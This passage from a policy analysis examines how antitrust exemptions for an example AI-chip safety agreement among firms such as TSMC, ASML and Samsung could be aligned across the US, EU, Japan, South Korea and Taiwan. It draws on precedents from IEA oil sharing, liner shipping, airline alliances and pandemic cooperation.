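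The US government could turn part of clause C into law by adding a condition to export licences that the buyer's AI be independently evaluated, alongside conditions like those it set in January 2026. The law would then require TSMC to refuse some foreign developers whose AI had not been evaluated. But an export control would not cover the American developer if it used its chips in the United States, so Congress would need to pass a separate law to make that developer accept evaluation.

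## Earlier industries with exemptions in several jurisdictions at once

Oil companies, shipping lines, airlines and medicine makers have cooperated across borders in ways that competition law normally forbids or makes risky. In each industry, more than one jurisdiction gave the companies an exemption or signalled that it would not act against them.

Several jurisdictions can each approve the same agreement under their own law, which lawyers can call parallel authorisation. The oil companies, shipping lines and airlines had such arrangements. During the pandemic, by contrast, European and American authorities mostly approved different projects at about the same time.

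| | Oil sharing | Liner shipping | Airline alliances | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What firms could do | Share data and redirect cargoes in an emergency | Share ships and, in some countries, agree on prices | Jointly set fares and schedules | Coordinate scarce medicines and equipment |
| Instruments | US statute; European Commission decisions | Statutes in the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; EU block exemptions | US immunity; EU commitments; approvals in Japan and South Korea | EU comfort letters; US review letters |
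| Supervisors | International Energy Agency, with US and European monitors | A US commission and Asian ministries | Transport and competition authorities | Competition authorities, with health and emergency agencies |
| Outcome | US defence still in use; European exemption ran out after two ten-year terms | EU exemptions ended in 2008 and 2024; others continue | Most continue, some with conditions | EU framework withdrawn in 2022 |

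### Emergency oil sharing

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut exports during a war with Israel, and importing countries competed for what was left. The oil companies controlled much of the supply, but they believed that American and European competition law prevented them from planning together. Each company dealt with the crisis alone, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) history of its first twenty years. A group of oil-importing countries founded the IEA in 1974 to handle the next emergency better.

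The International Energy Agency's (IEA) oil-sharing system can start when a member country, or the membership as a whole, loses or expects to lose 7 percent of its oil supply. The IEA then works out which countries are entitled to more oil and which have to give some up. Companies offer to redirect tankers to the countries entitled to more from those that have to give some up, and the agency decides which offers to accept. If too few companies volunteer, governments can order deliveries.

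The agency could not run this system without the industry, because only the companies had detailed figures on production, trade and stocks. By the mid-1990s about forty companies, with an estimated 70 percent of the international oil supply, were reporting confidential data. In an emergency, company experts would go to Paris to help match offers with needs. They would remain company employees but answer only to the IEA.

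The companies were willing to help but delayed some early preparations until American and European authorities had dealt with the legal risk. The United States first did so in 1975 through section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Congress soon replaced that arrangement with section 252 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which is the only route to antitrust immunity for this work under the U.S. Code.

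A company gets the defence by joining a voluntary agreement with the US government and following its terms. The Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) sets out strict controls:

- The Energy Department invites each company to join, and the Attorney General has to approve the choice.
- A full-time federal employee must attend every meeting, and the government keeps a full record, with a verbatim transcript where practicable.
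- Outside an emergency, companies may exchange confidential data only of types that the Energy Department has approved in writing with the Attorney General's agreement. The department or the IEA normally combines the data first to hide individual companies' figures.
- A company expert who sees a competitor's data while working for the IEA may not pass it to his employer, except where the allocation of oil requires it.
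- The Attorney General can revoke the agreement at any time, but this ends the defence only for future conduct.

Once the President declares an international supply emergency, companies carrying out an approved plan can also share tankers and pipelines, and even agree to increase or decrease oil production. American law therefore already allows something close to clause D (output cap). But the reduction would have to be part of a programme for distributing scarce oil, and companies would normally have only 90 days after the emergency ended to finish what they had begun.

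The defence is broader than the one in the July 2026 bill on AI. It covers claims under state laws similar to federal antitrust law, as well as claims for breach of contract. A company that redirects a tanker fails to deliver to the original buyer, who could still have sued if the defence had covered only antitrust claims.

This protection required a lot of paperwork. The IEA's history describes the American system as burdensome at times. *U S Oil Companies Involvement in the International Energy Program*, a report on a trial run, predicted problems with confidential data, government monitoring and record-keeping.

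The time limits caused more trouble. Congress first enacted the defence for only two years and then had to keep renewing it, which led to a short gap in coverage and longer periods of uncertainty. Congress's audit office, the GAO, noted that the authority would expire in June 1985 without another extension. The authority came close to expiring again during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. Congress removed the expiry date in 2005.

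The defence also covered only the sharing of oil between countries, but from 1984 the IEA's members increasingly planned to release oil from their emergency stocks instead. During the Gulf crisis, the agency could not ask American companies for their views on its plan to release stocks, because section 252 did not cover stock releases. Congress extended the defence to them in 1998, seven years after the crisis ended. A law on AI chips could easily become outdated in the same way, since it would have to describe in advance the cooperation that companies might need.

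In 1976 the European Commission's director-general for competition, Willy Schlieder, wrote in a letter that the planned cooperation was not in itself incompatible with the competition rules if the companies met certain conditions. By the early 1980s the companies doubted that this letter would protect them if a member state or a private claimant sued, so they asked for a formal exemption under what is now Article 101(3). The Commission granted one for ten years in December 1983 and extended it for another ten in February 1994.

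ASML could not move from a letter to a decision in this way today, because the EU stopped taking requests for exemptions around the time the second ten-year period ended. Oil companies in Europe now have to assess their own cooperation too.

Little is known about how well the sharing system would work. The Department of Energy reported in 1998 that the IEA's members had never triggered it. In 1979 Sweden asked to start it after losing more than 7 percent of its supply during the Iranian revolution, but too few other members supported the request. The agency consulted the oil companies instead, and several offered to consider helping Sweden. The shortage eased before anyone had to redirect oil under the system.

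The agency's other emergency powers faced their largest test in 2026, when war with Iran nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz. In March the IEA's 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil from their reserves. The United States promised 172 million, Japan 80 million and South Korea 22.5 million, according to Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026). Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports that about 330 million barrels had reached the market by mid-October and that some members were releasing more than they had promised.

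Section 252 was still in use during this crisis. The Department of Energy's *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2026) announced two days of meetings in Paris in June, where oil companies and government officials would discuss topics including the American industry's response. The Justice Department, the FTC and the European Commission could all send representatives. The exemption made it easier for companies to advise governments, but it is hard to say how much oil it added. IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) also credits other shipping routes, other suppliers and flexible refiners.

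Clause A (order reports) of the example agreement most resembles the oil system, if the chipmakers report to an independent body as the oil companies report to the IEA. The oil system has no equivalent of clause C (refusal to supply), because its purpose is to get oil to countries that lack it.

The IEA is a weaker precedent for Clause D. Its members are mostly importers, so sharing oil protects their own consumers, and they agreed in advance how large a shortage would trigger sharing. A chip cap would create a shortage, and there is no agreed measure of when AI has become dangerous enough to justify a cap. Taiwan and South Korea would also lose export income for a benefit that the whole world would share. Taiwan could not take part through the IEA in any case. The IEA's website (2026) lists the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as members and China as an associate, but not Taiwan.

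### Liner shipping

Shipping lines run ships on fixed schedules, whether or not the ships are full. From the 1870s they formed conferences, whose members agreed on freight rates and often on capacity. Governments tolerated conferences because they thought price wars would make services unreliable. Today's container lines mostly use consortia or larger alliances, in which they share space on one another's ships but sell it separately.

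The United States has exempted such agreements among shipping lines from antitrust law since 1916. Under the Shipping Act of 1984, the Federal Maritime Commission oversees them in place of ordinary antitrust enforcement. The lines file each agreement with the commission, and the agreement normally takes effect after 45 days. The commission can ask for more information, monitor the lines, and seek a court order if an agreement is likely to unreasonably raise costs or reduce service. Customers cannot claim antitrust damages over conduct that the Act covers.

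Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also give the main role to a ministry. Shipping lines notify the transport minister of their agreements in Japan, report them to the oceans minister in South Korea, and seek recognition for them from the transport ministry in Taiwan. In 2016 Japan's competition authority, the Japan Fair Trade Commission, concluded that there was no longer a good reason for the exemption, but the transport ministry kept it.

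The EU has gradually withdrawn from this group. From 1987 it had a block exemption that let shipping conferences fix prices, but it abolished this in October 2008 while other countries kept theirs. Lines serving Europe had to leave their conferences on those routes but could still belong to conferences elsewhere. A separate exemption from 1995 let consortia share ships if their market share was 30 percent or less.

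The European Commission let the consortia exemption lapse on April 25, 2024. It had found that the exemption saved shipping lines little in legal costs and no longer did much to help smaller lines compete. Freight rates had also risen enormously during the pandemic, and customers had complained about the lines' profits and poor service.

Shipping lines continued to share ships anyway. In February 2025, the Danish line Maersk and the German line Hapag-Lloyd began the Gemini alliance. Lines from Japan (ONE), South Korea (HMM) and Taiwan (Yang Ming) started the Premier Alliance the same month. Both alliances filed their agreements with the US Federal Maritime Commission, which asked for more information before the agreements took effect. In Europe, the lines had to judge for themselves whether their agreements complied with Article 101.

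This is encouraging for clause B (location standard) because it suggests companies will continue useful cooperation without an exemption if they expect it to be lawful. It is weak evidence for clause D, because an alliance can argue that sharing ships lowers costs and lets each line offer more sailings, whereas the cap would reduce what customers can buy. Two years is also a short time to see whether the Commission or a customer will challenge an alliance.

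An earlier plan failed because one country objected. In 2014 Maersk, MSC and CMA CGM, then the three largest shipping lines, wanted to combine ships on the main east–west routes in a network called P3. The American commission let the agreement take effect, and the European Commission decided not to open a case. China's commerce ministry then blocked the network under its merger rules, mainly because the three would have had about 47 percent of capacity between Asia and Europe. The companies abandoned P3 everywhere, since sharing ships on those routes made little sense without calling at Chinese ports.

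Maersk and MSC formed a smaller, looser alliance instead. Chipmakers might similarly keep clauses A and B if an authority rejected C or D. But a country that buys many chips or hosts important factories could stop the whole agreement, even if every other country approved it.

An exemption can be uncertain even within a single country, as in South Korea. In January 2022 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined 23 shipping lines about 96 billion won for agreeing between 2003 and 2018 on freight rates to Southeast Asia. The lines said that shipping law allowed these agreements. The commission replied that the lines had not properly reported the agreements or consulted their customers, while the oceans ministry sided with the lines. A Seoul court ruled in 2024 that the commission had no power to punish the Taiwanese line Evergreen, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling in April 2025. A chipmaker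 with approval from a South Korean industry ministry would therefore want the commission's agreement too.

### Airline alliances

Limits on foreign ownership make it difficult for international airlines to merge, so they sometimes form joint ventures that work much like mergers. The partners set fares and schedules together on certain routes and share the revenue. Such an agreement between competitors would normally be a cartel, but passengers can gain from better connections and cheaper combined tickets.

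In the United States, the Department of Transportation can approve a joint venture between airlines and give it antitrust immunity. If the venture would substantially reduce competition, the department must find that it meets a serious transport need or brings important public benefits, and that no reasonably available alternative would do so with less harm to competition. The Justice Department can comment but does not decide. The first modern grant went to Northwest and the Dutch airline KLM in 1993, soon after the United States and the Netherlands signed an "open skies" agreement that lifted restrictions on flights between them. The United States has generally required such an agreement before granting immunity.

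The EU does not offer airlines immunity. The Commission examines their ventures under Article 101, and if it has concerns, it can make the airlines' promises to address them legally binding without deciding whether the airlines broke the law. Most of these promises involve airport slots, the rights to land and take off at particular times. A new competitor can use the slots to start flying on a route where the partners have become too strong.

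Authorities disagreed most openly about a venture between United, Continental, Lufthansa and Air Canada. In June 2009 the US Justice Department warned that broad immunity would harm competition on some routes and that the airlines could achieve many of the benefits without it. The Department of Transportation approved most of the request in July but excluded some routes. The European Commission had opened its own investigation in April and closed it in May 2013, after the airlines promised to give up slots for a competitor between Frankfurt and New York. For most of that time the airlines were cooperating, with immunity from American antitrust law but not from European competition law.

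The European and American regulators coordinated better on American Airlines, British Airways and Iberia. On July 14, 2010, the Commission accepted the airlines' promises to release slots for flights from London to New York, Boston, Dallas and Miami. Six days later, the Department of Transportation granted them immunity on the condition that they make four pairs of Heathrow slots available to competitors. The airlines could satisfy both authorities because neither required anything that the other prohibited. When the promises to the Commission expired in 2020, the British competition authority, which was running its own investigation, made the airlines keep the slots available.

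Some Asian governments have approved the same airline ventures as the United States. In 2010 both the American and Japanese transport authorities approved ventures between American Airlines and Japan Airlines and between United and ANA. South Korea approved a venture between Delta and Korean Air in 2018, after the United States did, but set conditions to keep the number of seats from falling. The parties to clause D would ask South Korea to approve nearly the opposite.

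Immunity can also depend on how a foreign government behaves. In September 2025 the US Department of Transportation ordered Delta and Aeromexico to end their joint venture by January 1, 2026. The department objected to Mexico's restrictions on flights at Mexico City's main airport, which it thought had distorted competition. The airlines challenged the order, and an appeals court suspended it in November. A chipmaker could likewise lose an exemption because of a dispute between governments, even if it did not cause the dispute.

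Like the airlines, the six signatories could not count on every authority approving the same terms, and they might have to accept each authority's conditions. To remedy a loss of competition between airlines, an authority can transfer slots to another airline that already has aircraft, and the new service can begin within months. But if clause D left buyers short of advanced chips, no authority could quickly create another foundry to supply them.

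### The Covid-19 pandemic

In early 2020 hospitals ran short of medicines, masks and other equipment, and companies wanted to know whether they could work together to relieve the shortages. On March 23 the competition authorities of the EU, its member states, Iceland and Norway issued a joint statement with the surveillance body that Iceland and Norway share. They said they would not actively intervene against necessary and temporary cooperation to prevent shortages, but would act against companies that used the crisis to form cartels or abuse their power.

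On April 8 the Commission published a temporary framework explaining what kinds of cooperation it would accept, and sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic medicine makers. The companies wanted to identify which hospital medicines were likely to run short and coordinate who would make more of each. Without coordination, they might all have made more of the same medicine and too little of another.

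The Commission required the companies to keep records of their meetings, exchange only the confidential information they needed, and let any manufacturer take part. It did not allow them to use the project to discuss prices. The Commission sent another letter in March 2021 for an event that matched vaccine developers with companies that had spare production capacity. It withdrew the framework in October 2022, once the worst shortages had passed.

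American authorities moved at a similar speed. On March 24, 2020, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer companies' questions about pandemic projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information; such reviews can otherwise take months. On April 4 the Justice Department told five medical suppliers, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, that it did not intend to challenge their work with the government to distribute protective equipment.

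In July it gave a similar answer to six companies developing antibody treatments. They could share information about factories, capacity and raw materials but not prices. AstraZeneca and GSK are British and AbCellera is Canadian, so foreign companies could use the procedure too. Private claimants could still sue despite the letters, as they could under the European assurances. For stronger protection, the government set up an agreement on medical supplies under section 708 that August.

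This precedent is most useful for its speed. The European authorities took only days to issue a joint statement. A safety agreement responding to a sudden danger from AI could not wait six months for approval in Taiwan or years for a new statute. Clause A could fit this approach well, because suppliers would exchange narrow information about an urgent risk.

The pandemic was also an unusually easy case for authorities. Everyone could see the emergency, health agencies could confirm which products were scarce, and the companies wanted to produce more. An authority reviewing clause D would have to judge a danger that experts dispute and then allow companies to produce less. The European and American authorities also did not have to settle a serious disagreement between jurisdictions about one agreement when they issued their letters.

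### Which arrangements lasted

Four industries are far too few to establish what makes an exemption work. They are also a biased sample, because exemptions that governments rejected are less well documented than those they adopted. The likely causes of success also occur together. Oil sharing had close supervision, government direction and a clear benefit to importing countries, so we cannot tell from its long life which of these mattered most.

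The cases are also hard to sort into successes and failures. Shipping alliances survived the loss of their European exemption, but price-fixing conferences on European routes ended when they lost theirs. The American oil defence has lasted half a century, but as of 1998 members had not used the sharing system it was written for. The pandemic arrangements were brief because everyone expected them to be temporary.

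With those reservations, the arrangements that lasted usually gave buyers a noticeable benefit, such as more sailings, better connections or oil during a shortage. Authorities could then approve the cooperation and limit the parts that mainly raised prices. P3 is a partial exception. Its members promised better service, but China still thought they would become too powerful.

Several of these exemptions also involved supervision by an independent body. Officials sat in on meetings in the oil system, the Federal Maritime Commission reviews shipping agreements, and transport departments attach conditions to airline ventures. Supervision did not prevent every failure, since regulators had watched shipping conferences for decades before Europe abolished their exemption. But it probably makes cooperation easier to defend, because an authority with the records can see whether companies have exceeded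 what it allowed.

Approvals did not have to be identical. Airlines could satisfy different American and European conditions at once, and alliances could file their agreements with US regulators while assessing for themselves whether they complied with EU law. Agreements failed when a country the companies could not avoid refused approval altogether, as China did with P3. In the example agreement, Taiwan and South Korea could block clause D in the same way, and the Netherlands and the EU could block ASML's participation.

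Expiry dates made the Commission ask whether shipping consortia still deserved special treatment, but they also left oil companies unsure whether they could help in a crisis. A short exemption would suit clause D, which is supposed to last only six months. It would suit clause B less well, because a company is unlikely to design chips for years around a standard whose legal protection may soon expire.

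The four precedents are least helpful for clauses C and D. Oil importers, passengers and hospitals were all supposed to benefit from the cooperation that affected them, whereas cooperation under these clauses would mostly leave chip buyers worse off.

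## Ways to align exemptions across jurisdictions, and the case for and against

The six signatories of the example agreement must comply with the competition laws of at least five jurisdictions: the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Published proposals about AI safety usually deal with one jurisdiction at a time, and most concern American law. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) proposes amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to cover limits on output if they demonstrably reduce a risk and the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. He mentions TSMC and ASML only as examples of concentration that antitrust law should address. Three state legislators who wrote AI safety laws have called for an independently verified pact to pace AI development, but they addressed the call to AI companies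 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

Nobody seems to have published a plan for an international exemption that names the chipmakers. The July 2026 bill in Congress would create a US exemption that foreign firms could use at their own risk. The other designs described here are analysis that combines legal tools that exist for other purposes.

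### The designs and the legal steps they need

If only Congress passed an exemption, foreign chipmakers could sign and accept the legal risk in other jurisdictions. This design needs only one statute. A chipmaker might try to limit its risk by having only its American subsidiary sign, but EU law treats a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking. Under *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Commission may presume that a parent controls the conduct of a wholly owned subsidiary. TSMC would therefore probably be liable in Europe for what its Arizona subsidiary agreed to. Nvidia would run a similar risk because, although it is American, it sells its chips in all five jurisdictions.

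A reciprocal exemption would make each country's permission depend on the others'. Congress could, for instance, exempt an agreement from American antitrust law only after the Attorney General certifies that other jurisdictions exempt the same conduct. The drafters would have to decide which jurisdictions must have matching exemptions. A test based on each company's home country is easy to write but protects the companies poorly, since a Korean exemption for Samsung does not stop a German buyer from suing under EU law. A better test would include every major market for the chips. Five jurisdictions would need ten separate two-way deals. One joint condition is simpler, but it would let any of the five delay the others' exemptions.

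Each legislature might also wait for the others to act first. They could avoid this by passing laws that take effect only once all the others have passed matching laws. Taiwan and South Korea would have to extend their lists of permitted cartels or pass special statutes, and Japan would have to create a new exemption. The EU could hardly make an exemption conditional in this way, because an agreement has to meet the four conditions of Article 101(3), and a matching foreign exemption is not one of them. At most, the Commission could time a block exemption to start on the same day as the other countries' exemptions.

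Parallel authorisation requires no change to existing laws. The six firms write one agreement, file it in all five jurisdictions in the same week, and let the authorities share its confidential parts with one another. They apply for approval in Taiwan, prior consultation in Japan, and a guidance letter or a finding of inapplicability in Brussels. A safety standard doesn't fit any of South Korea's four permitted purposes, so the firms would have to ask the authority there whether the agreement unfairly restricts competition at all. In the United States they could request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Two of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce recommended these letters, and one stressed that replies should be prompt. If the authorities set different conditions, the firms follow the strictest one on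 each point.

A treaty could set a single rule, including a bar on private claims, and require every party to write it into law. In the United States, the President could submit the treaty to the Senate, where it would need two-thirds of the votes, or ask both houses to approve it by ordinary majorities. An executive agreement made by the President alone would be quicker but could not normally override the antitrust statutes.

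The Commission can't bind the EU alone. It concluded the 1991 competition agreement with the United States by itself, and in 1994 the Court of Justice annulled that act because the power to conclude it belonged to the Council. Even a treaty that the Council approved would rank below the EU's founding treaties, so it could not legalise a cartel that fails the four conditions. Clause D (output cap) would stay illegal in the EU unless every member state ratified a change to Article 101.

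Under separate national mandates, each government would order the companies within its reach to take the safety measure, ideally in similar words, so the firms would have nothing to agree on. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would do this for clause B (location standard) by requiring a location check in advanced AI chips that need an export licence. A mandate could even cover clause D, because competition law does not stop a legislature from limiting production by law, as the EU did with milk quotas from 1984 to 2015.

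Similar laws could still produce different results if countries enforce them unevenly. For example, a smuggler would place orders through the country with the fewest inspectors. A study of export controls by CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, surveys the powers of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and finds that a lack of legal authority only partly explains why allies' controls differ from American ones. Allies' capacity to enforce the rules and their willingness to act also matter.

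Foreign firms could instead do only what needs no exemption, while American companies used whatever exemption Congress gave them. TSMC would screen its own customers and report suspicious orders to Taiwan's government. Samsung and ASML would help write an open standard but remain free to ignore it. No company would promise another anything about customers or output. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under current antitrust law, and Miller describes several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. But a firm that is free to ignore a standard may do so when a large customer objects.

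| Design | Clauses A and B | Clauses C and D | Where liability remains | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption alone | A lawful in the US and B partly covered; elsewhere both depend on careful drafting | Doubtful in the US; mostly unlawful elsewhere | EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China | One act of Congress, then no wait |
| Reciprocal exemption | Lawful where matching laws are in force | Lawful in the US and Asia if legislators choose; very unlikely in the EU | EU for C and D; countries outside the arrangement | Probably years |
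| Parallel authorisation | Narrow versions can be lawful in all five | Authorities would very probably refuse both | Private claims, except where an approval binds the courts | Three to six months in Taiwan, one or two in Japan and South Korea, no deadline in Brussels |
| Treaty or executive agreement | Lawful among the parties | C uncertain and D unlawful in the EU; both possible elsewhere | EU for anything that fails the four conditions; countries that don't join | Several years for a treaty; less for an executive agreement, which gives little protection |
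| Separate mandates | Lawful, with no agreement needed | Possible if governments order them | Anything beyond the order; countries that reject it | Months under existing export powers, longer for new statutes |
| Only acts that need no exemption | Careful versions lawful | Neither | Dominant firms that refuse customers alone; contacts that look like a secret agreement | None |

The time shown for parallel authorisation applies only to clauses A and B. For clauses C (refusal to supply) and D, several legislatures would have to change the law before the companies could usefully apply, and the process would then take about as long as a reciprocal exemption.

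### The case for aligning exemptions

The argument for aligning exemptions has four premises: AI safety depends on cooperation from non-US chipmakers, legal risk deters them from cooperating, a US exemption does not remove that risk, and aligned exemptions would remove it.

Some measures need fewer of the firms than others, and those measures may also need fewer exemptions. Clause C would have no force without the companies that control the supply of chips. But AI developers don't need a chipmaker to test one another's models, report incidents, or pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Clause B may not need all six firms, since Nvidia has already built optional software that can indicate which country its chips are in. Where a government can require a measure by law, the firms have to obey it but don't have to agree with one another.

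The claim that legal risk deters chipmakers is plausible but poorly documented. Oil companies held back from emergency planning in the 1970s until the authorities offered them protection. Felstead notes that OpenAI and Anthropic limited a 2025 joint evaluation to publicly released models, and suggests that they may have feared regulators. But they also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from each other.

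No chipmaker is publicly known to have turned down a safety agreement because of competition law. TSMC, Samsung and ASML are working together on larger masks without any exemption, so they don't avoid all cooperation that carries some legal risk. They may have little reason to join a safety agreement, because they would lose sales by refusing customers. In September 2026, according to Law360, a senior American official said enforcers need to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem. The chipmakers could learn more about their legal risk by bringing a concrete plan to the authorities before anyone passes a law.

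The best-supported premise is that a US exemption leaves the risk in place, but how much this matters varies by clause. Under clause D, ASML and TSMC would still risk fines in the billions in Europe and Taiwan. Under clauses A (order reports) and B, the remaining risk is much smaller because careful versions are probably lawful without an exemption. Aligning exemptions would therefore help the chipmakers most with the clauses that foreign governments have the least reason to permit.

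Aligned exemptions would remove the risk only if they covered the same conduct, because an act is safe everywhere only if every jurisdiction allows it. Suppose that Congress exempted limits on AI training, Taiwan approved a common chip specification, and the European Commission accepted a shared list of suspicious buyers. Each would have allowed some cooperation on AI safety, but no single act would be clearly protected in all three jurisdictions. Other countries where the chips are sold, such as the United Kingdom and India, also have their own competition laws.

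Each additional approval the firms need also lowers the chance of success. If each of five jurisdictions had a 70 percent chance of approving a text (an invented figure) and decided independently, the chance of all five approving it would be only 17 percent. In practice their decisions would influence one another. An early approval by the EU would probably make South Korea and Taiwan more willing to approve, and an early refusal less willing.

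There is a separate argument for making exemptions reciprocal. If only the United States exempted clause D, buyers everywhere would pay more for chips and other countries would share in any gain in safety, but only American buyers would lose their antitrust claims. A reciprocal condition prevents this. It also gives Taiwan and South Korea a reason to cooperate, because TSMC and Samsung would gain protection from triple damages in American courts.

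But reciprocity penalises companies for what their governments fail to do. Samsung would lose its American protection if the Korean legislature did not pass a matching exemption, which Samsung does not control. Countries that mostly buy chips would also gain little from reciprocity. The condition makes some sense for clause D, where governments would be sharing a sacrifice, but little for clause A, because a warning about a smuggler is useful even if only two firms can exchange it.

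### Cartels, independence, delay and damages

Chip buyers would have good reason to distrust an exemption that governments granted during a shortage. Samsung and SK Hynix's predecessor both belonged to the DRAM cartel, and the OECD explains that the risk of collusion rose as memory chips became interchangeable, makers followed common standards, and a few companies shared a lot of information. Clauses A and B would increase both standardization and information sharing. Supporters could reply that advanced processors are far less interchangeable than ordinary memory, and that the exemption could exclude prices and output and send every report through an independent body. That is a good answer for clauses A and B, but it doesn't work for clause D, because clause D caps output, which the exemption would exclude.

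A negotiated exemption could also weaken the independence of competition authorities. Many of them decide cases without instructions from ministers, which makes it harder for a well-connected company to get favours through its government. If diplomats promised an exemption as part of a trade deal, the authority would come under pressure to find legal reasons to grant it.

Parallel authorisation largely answers this objection, since each authority applies its own law and can refuse. The EU's competition chief, who regards competition as a protection against AI risks, might well refuse. Elected legislators are entitled to put safety above competition, as supporters of a broader exemption can argue, but they should do so openly by passing a statute instead of pressuring the authority.

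Approval in Taiwan alone could take as long as clause D would last, so governments could approve a text in advance and leave it unused until an agreed trigger, as they did with oil. The trigger for oil is a measured loss of supply. Felstead proposes triggers for AI such as a newly identified vulnerability or an emergent dangerous capability, which developers and safety institutes could look for in tests. Experts would still disagree about how dangerous a capability has to be to count as a trigger, and the signatories might have to wait for them to settle it.

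Guidance from an authority is quicker to issue and easier to correct than a statute, which is partly why one of the Chamber's experts preferred it. That flexibility is less attractive to a chipmaker, which designs hardware years ahead and would want to know that the authority won't withdraw its guidance partway through that work.

Removing private damages would be unfair to some buyers. A cloud company that pays more because of a safety agreement is helping to pay for a benefit that its competitors and the public also enjoy. As a compromise, legislators could let buyers recover their actual loss but not three times as much, as American law already does for registered research ventures. European legislators have less freedom because the Court of Justice based the right to damages on the EU treaty itself in *Courage v Crehan* (2001). Ordinary legislation therefore cannot abolish that right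 for an agreement that breaches Article 101. ASML would be safe from such claims only if the agreement met the four conditions or fell outside the prohibition.

### Taiwan, China and pressure from Washington

The agreement would achieve little without TSMC, but Taiwan is difficult to include in a treaty because most countries do not recognise it as a state. Governments could instead sign through the bodies that manage their unofficial relations with Taiwan. The United States did this for a trade agreement in June 2023, and Congress approved it by statute two months later. Parallel authorisation is simpler, because TSMC can apply to Taiwan's own commission and no government has to sign anything with Taiwan.

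China would probably stay outside any of these arrangements but could still apply its competition law to the signatories, as it did to the shipping lines in the P3 network. It already objects to allied cooperation on AI supply chains. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, describes one such effort as an "exclusive small circle". This objection is much stronger against some clauses than others. Clauses A and B can work without China's consent and are partly meant to expose smuggling to Chinese buyers. Clause D would give Chinese chipmakers six months in which their strongest foreign competitors could not expand.

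There is also little political support for a joint limit. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed pacing AI development conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be unachievable. Without the US government's support, the parties to clause D would have no realistic chance of getting an American exemption for foreign governments to match.

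Allies might resent American pressure to change their competition laws. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, by Calcara, argues that the second Trump administration tends to treat allies as "export destinations" rather than as partners with their own interests. Calcara also expects that, unless the EU becomes more united, its promises to buy American chips and invest in the United States will keep shaping its AI policy. The EU made those promises to avoid higher tariffs and tighter export controls. A government that accepted an exemption under such pressure might abandon it once the pressure eased.

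American leverage would also be less effective here than it has been with export controls, because a Dutch minister can grant or refuse an export licence but cannot tell a Dutch judge to dismiss a damages claim against ASML. The United States could reduce the resentment by letting other governments write the common text, and it has some reason to, since it depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But its allies would still have to believe that American policy would not change while the agreement lasted.

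### Pax Silica as a place to negotiate

Most of the governments concerned already belong to Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, and the number had risen to 25 by August 2026. Calcara wrote in April that the Netherlands was hesitating to join an American-led initiative that sidelined the EU. The Netherlands joined in June, and Martindale calls it an important addition because of ASML. The EU signed in the same week (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

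Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces the full declaration in *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). In this short statement of shared aims, the signatories encourage partnerships in semiconductors, minerals, energy and AI models, want to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, and recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. The declaration does not mention competition law, antitrust or exemptions. It uses the phrases "fair competition" and "fair market practices" in relation to dumping and other "non-market practices", not cartels. The signatories worry about overcapacity because it discourages private investment, and they want access to more technology from trusted partners, so their concern gives little support to a production cap.

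On November 15, 2026, ten governments signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and promised to protect them together. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). This narrower group leaves out the EU and the home governments of ASML (the Netherlands) and TSMC (Taiwan).

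The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on "safe harbours and supply chain security hubs". Here "safe harbours" probably means secure places for industry and trade, rather than the antitrust sense of conduct that the law promises not to punish. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes the group's subject as secure industrial hubs. The working group on technology security would be a more natural place to discuss clause B.

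The US State Department is also planning a cargo verification system, starting in Panama, that would use cryptography to confirm a shipment's contents and AI to help assess its risk. It could complement clause B, since customs officers would check chips in transit and the location standard would check them after delivery. The department has proposed up to $50 million for the system, but as of November 17, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

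Pax Silica's priorities fit poorly with the stricter clauses. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the State Department has always presented it as an AI initiative more than a semiconductor one. Some commentators have instead described it as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, which is close to what clause C would do. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government that had just signed that declaration would find it awkward to require chipmakers to cut off untested developers.

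Members also get fairly little for joining. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* reports that they receive "concierge" help with buying American AI products, while foreign companies appear unable to join the consortia in a related US export programme. Washington would probably have to offer more before another government gave up its own buyers' claims against the chipmakers.

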